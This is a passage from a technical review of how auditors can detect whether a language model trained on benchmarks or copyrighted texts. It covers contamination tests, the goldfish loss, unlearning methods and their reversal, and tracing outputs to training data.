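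Likelihood tests look for unusually low loss on the test questions. For MMLU questions in the largest *Hubble* model, the loss score had an AUC of 0.529 when the training data contained one copy of each question, 0.628 with four copies and 0.857 with 16. These AUCs measure how well the score classifies single questions, but an auditor usually wants to know about a whole benchmark. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen questions, chance would typically move the AUC by only about 0.013. An AUC of 0.529 would then be weak evidence of contamination, and the 0.58 that Min-K%++ achieved with one copy would be strong evidence. Comparable unseen questions are hard to find, though, because few benchmarks hold back a random share of their questions.

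Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid this problem by using the order of the questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the benchmark file should find the published order no more probable than a random one. A model that memorized the file will expect question 13 after question 12. The simplest version of the test shuffles the questions m times and computes

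p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, however strong the evidence. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into 50 groups of neighbouring questions and computed for each group

s = ln P(published order) − average of ln P(shuffled order)

Without contamination, s should average about zero across the groups. An average well above zero is evidence that the model trained on the file.

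The contamination test was tried on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. The p-values were close to zero for every test set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and the test sometimes detected contamination with only two copies. It found little evidence of contamination in four public models.

Token dropping should weaken these likelihood tests only slightly, because they add up evidence from many tokens. When Hans and colleagues ran membership tests on passages with 50 copies, the loss score still had an AUC of 0.995 at k = 3, although it caught few members at a very strict cut-off. Deduplication is a bigger problem because a single copy often leaves too little evidence to detect. A developer who shuffles the questions or stores each one as a separate document also removes the evidence that comes from their order.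 All of these tests need token probabilities, which the newest commercial models often don't provide.

The last method compares scores on old and newly written questions. It needs only the model's answers, but a lower score on the new questions may just mean that they are harder. MaxxBench, for example, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Without a model known to be uncontaminated for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of that drop comes from memorization.

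Comparing scores on the original and fresh questions can also miss contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) planted contamination that raised scores by 49 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and an audit with fresh questions detected none of it. The fresh versions reworded each question but kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorized the options did equally well on both.

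### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. The original human-written fix is called the gold patch. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon used it widely to report progress. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

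Faulty tests were part of the reason. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. For example, some tests required a particular function name that wasn't given in the issue.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that such a parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django introduced it in 4.1.

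To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to try to get the target model to reveal details of the task. It could change the system instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply, and adapt its approach based on earlier answers.

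After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new task-specific information the reply contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had the solution and could have given it away, so a second judge checked every strong case for this. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed by hand the strong cases that they published, one for each target model:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a Django task, described the issue and wrote out the gold patch with the correct line numbers. The patch changes the end of a username pattern in two places.
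- Claude Opus 4.5, given the ID and a short description of a task from the astronomy library Astropy, named the right file and method and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word.
- GPT-5.2, given part of the issue text and the ID of another Django task, produced the new condition that the patch had added to the login code.

The Gemini case is the most convincing of the three because the prompt contained almost nothing to guess from. Claude quoted only lines that the patch deleted. Those lines were already in Astropy's public code, so Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix.

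GPT-5.2 had memorized the key line of the gold patch but not the whole patch. It put the condition in the wrong place, where it would reject logins that identify the user by another field, such as an email address. OpenAI nevertheless describes the answer as the exact gold patch.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. This is probably right, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. It advised other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark too, and to use SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete gold patch. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

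### What would remain without quotable patches

Token dropping would put long, exact patches most at risk. A 200-token patch contains about four dropped tokens at k = 50 and about 50 at k = 4. But code is often predictable, so a model could guess many of the dropped tokens. Hans and colleagues suggest that developers might drop more tokens from code than from other text.

Memorization of Django's patches would also be hard to suppress because the same code appears in different forms. A patch file marks each changed line with a plus or minus sign, while the finished source code doesn't, so the two versions get different goldfish masks, as other near-copies do. A patch from a little-known project, with few copies online, would be better protected from memorization.

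GPT-5.2's line about usernames is only about a dozen tokens long. The chance that the mask leaves all 12 tokens in the loss is 78% at k = 50 and 3% at k = 4, so a low drop rate might not even prevent the model from quoting the line.

The evidence about `edit_only` would probably still appear at either setting, because GPT-5.2 recalled a name and a rough version number without quoting anything, and the name is very short and appears in many contexts, such as release notes, manuals and tutorials. But a programmer who knows Django well might also know the name. The recall is therefore good evidence that knowledge from training helped the model pass an unfair test, but much weaker evidence that the model trained on the benchmark.

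Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, separated these levels of knowledge. Human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece and recorded whether the model supplied details it had not yet received, such as the affected files, the logic of the fix, or the patch and tests. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and supplied details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. Suppression would mainly threaten the evidence from patch and test details.

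Some signs of contamination are easier than others to produce by guessing. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports that models could name the file with the bug from the issue text alone up to 76% of the time, and up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark. An auditor who relied on file names would have to allow for correct guesses.

Chen and colleagues also tested coding agents on disguised versions of the projects. They renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with GPT-5.4-mini falling from 46.8% to 35.6%. Renaming lowered scores the most, while rewording the issue made almost no difference.

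The disguise might just have made the tasks harder, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them, or about 19 tasks, both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the disguise removed an advantage from familiarity, but a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, and the sample is too small to rule that out. The method has the advantage of not requiring the model to quote anything, but it can't distinguish familiarity with Django from knowledge of the test answers.

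A model can also learn what a piece of code does without being able to repeat it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on particular functions. They asked both versions to complete each function, then ran the original and the completions on the same inputs. For 0.3% to 3.4% of functions, only the later version wrote code that behaved like the original, and the text was too different for a standard comparison to flag it. Text comparison missed more than 90% of all the functions that the behavioral test identified as memorized.

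Audits that compare a model's solutions with the gold patch can miss answers the model learned but doesn't recite. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tests, found that solutions were too different from the gold patches to be verbatim copies, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorization. It also reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. If a screen like this looks for copied text, it will flag fewer problems in a model trained with token dropping, even if the model benefited just as much from seeing them.

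Short facts from hidden tests are more durable evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated apparent hidden test rules that weren't in its instructions while it worked, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers asked for its instructions on a music task, it listed the permitted range of all four voices, but vocal ranges are fairly standard, so it could have guessed them. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in a separate investigation. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

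### How much one copy helps

The randomized *Hubble* experiments measure more cleanly how much a model gains from seeing test questions. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, including one copy of the test questions in the training data raised accuracy on those questions for PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Accuracy on held-back questions improved little. It rose slightly on PopQA and in some HellaSwag settings, and fell on WinoGrande.

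The models learned the test questions in a surprisingly narrow way. Each WinoGrande question has a twin with slightly different wording and the opposite answer, and Wei and colleagues inserted only one of each pair. The models did worse on the missing twin than on questions from pairs they had never seen. They also did worse on seen questions in a new format than on unseen questions. Models that trained on paraphrased MMLU questions scored no better than chance on the originals.

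Facts about people transferred much better. When given the rest of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies picked out a missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better if there had been many copies. The models may have memorized the wording of multiple-choice questions without learning the facts behind the answers, whereas varied biographies forced them to learn the facts.

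These results are encouraging for audits that use fresh questions, since inflation limited to the exact test items should show up as a gap between scores on old and new questions, as long as the new ones are different enough. In ELLie, a small language test, many questions have the same first sentence. The *Hubble* models answered over half of the held-back ELLie questions correctly, while models that had seen none of the test scored close to zero. An auditor who used those held-back questions as fresh ones would have badly underestimated the contamination.

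### Answers between the dropped tokens

All of these *Hubble* models were trained with the ordinary loss. A goldfish model could show the same inflation while reciting far less, because test answers are usually much shorter than the questions. The table gives the chance that the mask drops none of the tokens the model has to produce.

| What the model has to produce | k = 4 | k = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
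| Answer letter (1 token) | 75% | 98% |
| Short answer (5 tokens) | 24% | 90% |
| Second half of a question (30 tokens) | 0.02% | 55% |
| Code solution (200 tokens) | about 10^−25 | 2% |

Suppose a model would score 50% on a multiple-choice test without contamination, and 100% if it memorized every answer letter. At k = 4, the mask drops the answer letter for about a quarter of the questions. If the model learns the other answers and still gets half of the masked questions right, it scores 87.5%. The mask has removed a quarter of the score inflation, but the model can almost never complete a question word for word. At k = 50, the score would be 99%.

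Longer answers don't necessarily solve the problem. HellaSwag is usually scored by which ending the model gives the highest probability, so the correct ending can rank first even if the mask dropped some of its tokens. A coding benchmark accepts any program that passes the tests, so a model that has learned how a solution works can pass even if it gets a masked variable name wrong.

Suppression could also make a contaminated model look better than an uncontaminated one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* corrected scores by marking every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. If Baidu had used a training method that prevented recitation but kept the score gains, this correction would have changed almost nothing and ERNIE would have stayed first.

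Some evidence suggests that goldfish models would keep those gains, since adding Wikipedia text raised their BoolQ scores as much as it raised an ordinary model's. But Wikipedia articles are not test questions with answers, and learning from an article that Canberra is the capital of Australia is different from learning that the answer to question 12 is C.

The concern may be overstated for models like Apertus. At k = 50, more than half of 30-token completions contain no dropped token, so an auditor could still detect that a model had memorized a benchmark of short questions. Apertus also did not memorize even the text between the gaps in its planted book passages, so it may not have learned many test answers from a few copies either. The worst case for an auditor is a model trained with heavy masking on enough copies of the benchmark to learn the answers.

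An auditor who knows the mask could use it to test for contamination. If a developer trained on the benchmark, the model should do better on questions whose answer letter stayed in the loss than on those whose letter the mask dropped. With 4,000 questions and k = 4, the mask would drop about 1,000 answers, and chance would typically move the difference in accuracy by about two percentage points. At k = 50, it would drop only about 80, and chance would typically move the difference by nearly six points. This test, which no one seems to have tried, needs no token probabilities or fresh questions. But the auditor has to guess how the questions were formatted in the training data, because a different layout changes the hash.

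### An experiment that would decide it

Nobody appears to have planted test questions in a model's training data under a token-dropping loss and then measured both the model's scores and how well detection methods work. The *Hubble* data and code are public, so researchers could adapt them for this experiment. They would train otherwise identical models with the ordinary loss and with the token-dropping loss at k = 4 and k = 50, randomly assigning each test question to appear between zero and 64 times. The questions should call for a mix of answer letters, short written answers and code. Some benchmarks should be included as whole files in their published order so that the order test can be evaluated.

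For each model, the researchers would measure accuracy on seen and held-back questions, then run the detection methods on the same questions. They would also need new versions of the questions with different wording and answer options. A final comparison should match the number of tokens that count in the loss.

This would not take much compute. A *Hubble* model with 1 billion parameters took about 1,130 GPU-hours to train on 100 billion tokens, so three runs for each of the three losses would take roughly 10,000. The repeated runs are important because accuracy on leaked questions varied by 8 to 9 points between four runs of the same model in *CleanScore*. Testing the models again after further training would be worthwhile, since *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that later reinforcement learning can also weaken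 detection signals while scores stay high.

If the goldfish models kept most of the extra accuracy on seen questions but could no longer complete those questions, auditors could learn very little about whether a score was inflated from a model's failure to recite the benchmark. If the models lost the extra accuracy along with the ability to recite, auditors could continue to use recitation as a rough guide.

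## Unlearning and editing after training

Deduplication and the goldfish loss limit what a model learns from a text during training. A developer can also change the model after it has learned the text, for instance if an author complains once training is over. The exact method is to delete the text from the corpus and retrain from scratch, but for a large model this takes about as much compute as the original training. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model to approximate the behavior of a retrained one.

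The order of events matters to an auditor because the model memorized the text before the developer tried to suppress it. The suppression can be too weak or too strong, and someone may still have a copy of the earlier model.

### Pushing a model away from a text

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. The software adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the texts to be forgotten, by minimizing

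gradient ascent objective = average of ln P(x) over those texts

P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text x. The objective has no lower limit, so the updates stay at full strength long after the model has forgotten the text. They also damage everything else that depends on the same weights.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares the model's current probability for the text with the original model's, P₀(x):

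NPO objective = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (P(x)/P₀(x))^β)

The ratio starts at 1, where the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the push falls to 54% of that strength once the text has become e^10 (about 22,000) times less probable, and to about 1% once it has become e^50 times less probable.

Neither objective protects the model's other abilities, so developers often add a second term for texts the model should keep. This term can be the ordinary training loss on those texts or a penalty for predicting them differently from the original model.

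Two other methods start by overtraining a copy of the model on the unwanted text. The task vector method subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter, which tried to remove the Harry Potter books, compares the two models' predictions and makes each token less probable to the extent that the overtrained copy favours it more than the original does.

### Eight methods on news and Harry Potter

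In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that later work on unlearning still uses. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter novels. Neither set of texts had been in the models' earlier training data. They tried eight methods of removing the novels and some of the articles from the models, and for comparison they also trained models without those texts.

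The benchmark measures verbatim recall with Rouge-L, on a scale of 0 to 100. It measures knowledge by scoring answers to questions about the removed texts in the same way. For membership leakage, it runs the Min-K% test on removed articles and on articles the model never saw, and computes

leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

The AUC here is the probability that a removed article scores as less familiar to the model than an unseen one, the reverse of the usual convention. Negative leakage therefore means that removed articles still score as more familiar than unseen ones, and positive leakage means that they score as less familiar. Lee and colleagues accept leakage within 5% of zero.

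The table gives the news results. Utility is the score on questions about articles the model was supposed to keep.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge | Leakage (%) | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + training on kept texts | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
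| Gradient ascent + penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + training on kept texts | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Five of the eight methods cut verbatim recall below the level of the retrained model. NPO with training on kept texts is the most instructive of these because the model reproduces almost nothing verbatim but still answers many of the questions about the removed articles.

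Lee and colleagues conclude that all but one method left severe leakage. The exception appears to be plain gradient ascent on news, but its leakage of 5.2% is just outside their own limit, and the resulting model couldn't answer any of the questions about the articles it should have kept. The model probably leaked little because it had become about equally bad at predicting everything. On the Harry Potter novels, gradient ascent's leakage was −25.0%, and no method came within 20% of zero.

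A verbatim score of zero is also suspicious, because the retrained model scored 20.8 without having seen the articles. An auditor who sees only text output could notice that a model scores far below that on one publisher's articles and normally on everyone else's.

### When unlearning goes too far

Unlearning can leave a model's loss on a removed article too low or too high compared with articles it never saw. Suppose those unseen articles have an average loss of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between articles. The table shows possible losses on one removed article after unlearning.

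| Model | Loss on the article | Distance from the average unseen article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.4 | 7 standard deviations below |
| Under-unlearned | 1.6 | 3 below |
| Retrained without the article | 2.5 | none |
| Over-unlearned | 7.0 | 15 above |

A standard membership test, which flags only low losses, would catch the first two models but rate the over-unlearned article as very unlikely to have been in the training data. An auditor who also looks for unusually high losses would catch it, because no ordinary article has a loss of 7. For comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.4 on any text. A loss above 10.4 on normal prose probably means that training has taught the model to avoid those words.

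The news results include real cases of this. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, so leakage of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Given one removed article and one unseen article, an auditor who guessed that the stranger-looking one had been removed would be right about 98% of the time.

An abnormally high loss shows that the developer trained the model against the text or something very similar. Developers usually do this because the text was in the training data, so an attempt to erase a text can be evidence that it was used. This evidence is not conclusive, because a cautious developer might unlearn every book named in a complaint without checking which ones it had used. Auditors also have to compare the text with others of a similar kind. NPO combined with training on kept texts made all the news articles look less familiar, the removed ones most of all, so an auditor who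 compared them with novels could wrongly flag the whole news section.

Unlearned strings may still be detectable even when a developer stops at the right average loss. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on 300 planted strings, 100 of them with personal information, and then tried to unlearn them. Over ten passes, the losses on the personal strings moved towards those of strings the model had never seen. A version of LiRA, the test that uses reference models, still identified them with nearly 80% accuracy.

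Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that when a membership test fails to detect a text, this doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it. Auditors calibrate these tests on ordinary members and non-members, and unlearned texts resemble neither. They propose instead estimating how far the unlearned texts have moved from members towards non-members, on a scale from 0 to 1. But that scale ends at non-members, so it could give an over-unlearned text a perfect score.

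### A one-step edit

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, remove texts by computing a single change to some of the model's weight matrices. Their software records the inputs that reach a matrix while the model reads r tokens of text to keep (X_r) and s tokens of text to remove (X_f). It then finds the change P that minimizes

(w_r/r) × ‖P X_r‖² + (w_f/s) × ‖P X_f − D‖² + μ × ‖P‖²

The first term keeps the matrix's output on the kept text nearly the same. The second moves its output on the removed text by a chosen amount D, which makes the correct next token less probable. D is largest for words that are much more common in the removed text than in the kept text. The last term keeps the change to the matrix small, and w_r, w_f and μ weight the three terms. The problem has an exact solution, which took about 20 seconds to compute on the MUSE models. SimNPO, a recent variant of NPO,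 took 36 minutes or more.

GROM's leakage was −3.8% on news and −0.2% on the Harry Potter novels, both within the accepted range. Its utility barely changed on the Harry Potter task, from the original model's 67.0 to 65.6, but fell from 54.3 to 26.4 on news. Batorski and colleagues also reran plain gradient ascent on news and got leakage of 20.1%, so they did not reproduce the one near-success from 2024.

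The Harry Potter result is good evidence that a developer can defeat this membership test without ruining the model. An auditor might still detect training on the books with other tests. GROM's verbatim recall on the novels was 2.4, compared with 14.3 for the retrained model, so its continuations resemble the books less than those of a model never trained on them. An auditor could check whether the model gives abnormally low probabilities to the books' most distinctive words.

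### Finding the text that a developer removed

Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer made a model unlearn one item on a list of candidates. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested how easily the auditor could find that item. They used 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B, most of which had unlearned a single question and its answer. Some of these questions were about fictitious authors that the model had learned about in fine-tuning, and others were about public figures it knew from pretraining.

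In the main test of the FUMA benchmark, the auditor sees five questions without answers and has to pick the one the model unlearned. The table gives the results for about 100 of the models.

| Evidence | Access needed | Correct picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | None | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text output | 23% |
| Loss on the question | Token probabilities | 20% |
| Change in loss since the original model | Token probabilities from both versions | 49% |
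| Size of the gradient | Weights | 41% |
| Gradient in the adapter relative to the rest | Weights with a separate adapter | 99% |

The adapter is a small set of extra weights, added using a method called LoRA. Deepak and colleagues trained only these weights and left the original ones unchanged. Unlearning raises the loss sharply around the removed question. Loss alone doesn't reliably identify that question, because a harder question can have a higher loss, but the steep rise produces a large gradient, especially in the adapter. The adapter test was still right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidate questions instead of five. In a test with no shortlist, it ranked topics first and then the questions within the top three topics. It found the right question among 2,878 for 90% of 30 models.

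The 99% result depends on favorable conditions. The auditor knew that exactly one of the five questions had been unlearned, and the software had made 600 passes over that single question. A developer can merge the adapter into the main weights before publishing a model, and then an auditor can't measure the adapter's gradient separately. The test picked the right question 33% of the time when it used only the gradient in the original weights. Deepak and colleagues did not test unlearning that changes all the weights, as most of the methods in MUSE do. Their results for an auditor without weights or an earlier version of the model are close to guessing.

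### Detecting that a model was edited

Showing that a developer edited a model is easier than showing what the developer removed. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell an original model from its unlearned version by their outputs. According to their conference poster, the models had unlearned hazardous knowledge through NPO or RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted topic. The classifier reached over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to that topic.

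This figure doesn't hold for every model. Wizwand's benchmark page *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists the study's detection accuracies on general exam questions as 95.8% for Yi-34B, 78.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and 53.7% for Zephyr-7B, compared with 50% for random guessing. According to a summary of the study on the site Paper Notes, the low figure for Zephyr comes from text output, and detection was nearly perfect with access to the model's internal activations.

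The classifier must be trained on examples of edited and unedited models, and an outsider rarely has both versions of a commercial model. The poster reports that a classifier trained on one model's activations also works well on others, so an auditor could train it on open models. But the auditor would still need the weights of the model under audit to apply the classifier to it.

Proof that a developer edited a model is weak evidence that the model was trained on a particular novel, because developers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge. It mainly gives the novelist a reason to ask what the developer removed. Evidence that the developer targeted that novel is much stronger, since developers have few reasons to unlearn a book that wasn't in the training data.

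### Comparing two versions

Auditing is much easier with an earlier copy of the model. In the FUMA tests, the loss on a question was useless by itself, but comparing it with the original model's loss identified the removed question about half the time. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes similar attacks that query both versions to infer whether a text was removed. An attacker with access to the weights can also reconstruct removed text. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing versions reveals more than an ordinary membership test on the original model. It also found that in an image classifier, unlearning some examples made many of the remaining ones easier to identify.

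An attacker may be able to extract removed data even after a developer retrains the model from scratch without it. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that does this by comparing the retrained model's predictions with the original's. Developers can't recall weights they have already published, so when they release a cleaned version, anyone with both models can look for the texts on which they differ most. This helps auditors, but it may also expose the person who asked for the deletion.

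### Bringing the text back

Unlearning often hides a text without removing it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on a small set of loosely related texts can reverse the unlearning. In an earlier version of the work, *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned LLMs Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, fine-tuning on general wiki articles about Harry Potter made a model output memorized text from the books word for word. Except for any passages quoted in the articles, that text must have come from the model's weights.

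*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared several unlearning methods, models and kinds of data, and also found that a little fine-tuning easily restores the original behaviour. The researchers identified only one case in which the forgetting seemed both permanent and limited to the target text.

An auditor may be able to recover unlearned text without fine-tuning, by rounding the model's weights. People often compress models by rounding each weight to one of 16 values (4-bit quantization), and unlearning can change weights by less than the rounding step. If the available values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.41 to 0.39 rounds to 0.4 either way. Batorski and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter models. SimNPO had cut verbatim recall from 99.6 to 0, but rounding the weights brought it back to 72.5. With GROM, rounding raised recall only from 2.4 to 2.9.

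An auditor who holds the weights should therefore keep testing after a model fails to recite a book. The auditor can first round the weights and repeat the test, which takes little compute, and then fine-tune the model briefly on related material and test again. That material must not contain the test passages. The auditor also needs controls, such as a comparable book that the model never saw or a model that never trained on the book, because fine-tuning can make a model better at guessing. If recall returns for the suspect book but not for the controls, that is strong evidence that the developer trained on the book. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do any of this unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

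### Pruning and steering

Some edits target recall of training text in general and don't need a list of texts to remove. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switch off some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Their software learns which heads it can switch off without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia articles.

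Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) correct the model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights, in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*. They first compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the memorized passages. The 10% of tokens where the model had the largest advantage over the reference accounted for 30% to 89% of its total advantage, depending on the model and data. They then contrast all the tokens where the model had any advantage with the rest to compute one direction in the activations that signals recall and another that makes the memorized token less probable. They apply the correction only when the recall signal passes a threshold.

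The table gives results for both methods. The perplexities come from different test texts, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Recall before | Recall after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning, GPT-2-XL | 5,540 passages | 473 | 10.08 | 9.16 |
| Pruning, Pythia-6.9B | 20,000 passages | 3,500 | 6.90 | 6.73 |
| Steering, Pythia-2.8B | 52.9% | 6.9% | 21.75 | 28.26 |
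| Steering, Pythia-6.9B | 89.3% | 7.0% | 19.46 | 29.15 |

Pruning probably harmed the model more than the small measured loss suggests. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose which heads to prune to suit Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other articles from the same collection. Removing 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads may well have done more harm outside Wikipedia. The choice of heads clearly matters, since removing the same number at random raised perplexity to 146.82. They tested recall only with greedy decoding, so random sampling might still produce some of the passages.

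Pruning also seems to leave traces of memorization in the model's probabilities. Before pruning, Pythia-2.8B typically gave its top choice about 6,600 times the probability of its second choice on memorized passages. Pruning cut this ratio to about 37, which was still higher than the ratio of about six on other passages. Some of the difference may be because memorized passages are easier to predict, which the researchers did not control for. Still, a loss test would probably work better than a recall test on the pruned model.

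Steering raised perplexity by 30% on the smaller Pythia model and 50% on the larger one, a large loss of performance for a commercial developer. It also worked poorly on heavily repeated text. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on personal records repeated eight times each, it reduced full recitation only from 100% to 84%. Steering isn't part of the weights, so an auditor who has them can run the model without it, but someone who uses the model through the developer's service can't turn it off.

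### Compared with suppression in pretraining

Auditors have fewer of these options when memorization is suppressed during pretraining. If a developer uses the goldfish loss from the start, no earlier version of the model learned the whole text. The loss on dropped tokens also doesn't overshoot, because training never pushes the model away from them. Fine-tuning on related texts could help the model guess a dropped token, but it can't restore one the model never learned.

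The goldfish loss leaves a trace in the model's loss on the kept tokens. Unlearning changes the loss directly, and careful tuning might bring it close to that of a model retrained without the text. An auditor with token probabilities but no weights could then do better against a goldfish model than against a well-unlearned one. An auditor who also has the weights would probably do better against the unlearned model, because many unlearned texts can be recovered. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of suppression on the same texts.

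## Tracing outputs to data and checking a developer's training record

An auditor who has a developer's training files can search them for a novel, no matter how well the developer suppressed the model's recall of it. But that search doesn't show which texts led the model to write a particular answer, or whether the developer used those files to train it. Auditors have separate tools for these questions. Text matching finds passages in the training data that appear word for word in a model's output. Influence estimation calculates how much training on each text changed the probability of an output. Verification checks whether the data a developer declares produced its model.

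### Matching output to a corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and users of its online demo can trace an answer back to that data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or about 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. It finds every run of words in the answer that appears verbatim in the data and isn't part of a longer match. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
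2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long runs and runs with rare words rank highest.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they match the question and answer.

The tool uses the same kind of alphabetical index as exact-substring deduplication. The longest match for any part of the answer is next to where that part would fall in the index, so one lookup finds it. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.46 seconds.

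Token dropping should reduce the number of matches. Suppose a model has memorized everything in a passage except the dropped tokens, guesses those correctly 35% of the time, and returns to the passage after each mistake. It would reproduce a 25-token sentence exactly 72% of the time at k = 50, but 1% of the time at k = 4. OLMoTrace would still match most sentences at k = 50, but at k = 4 it would find mostly fragments of about five tokens.

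No one seems to have run OLMoTrace on a goldfish model, but *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar effect by testing the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed word. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing tool on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. The new names broke the snippets into short pieces that many files share. Dropped tokens would break up matches in the same way, though they would leave more of the distinctive names intact.

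Fewer matches don't necessarily mean less influence. A goldfish model that paraphrases an article may have learned as much from it as a model that recites it, but only reciting produces long matches. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove influence either. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found ten documents with the same words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from a document that phrases it differently.

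### Estimating influence with gradients

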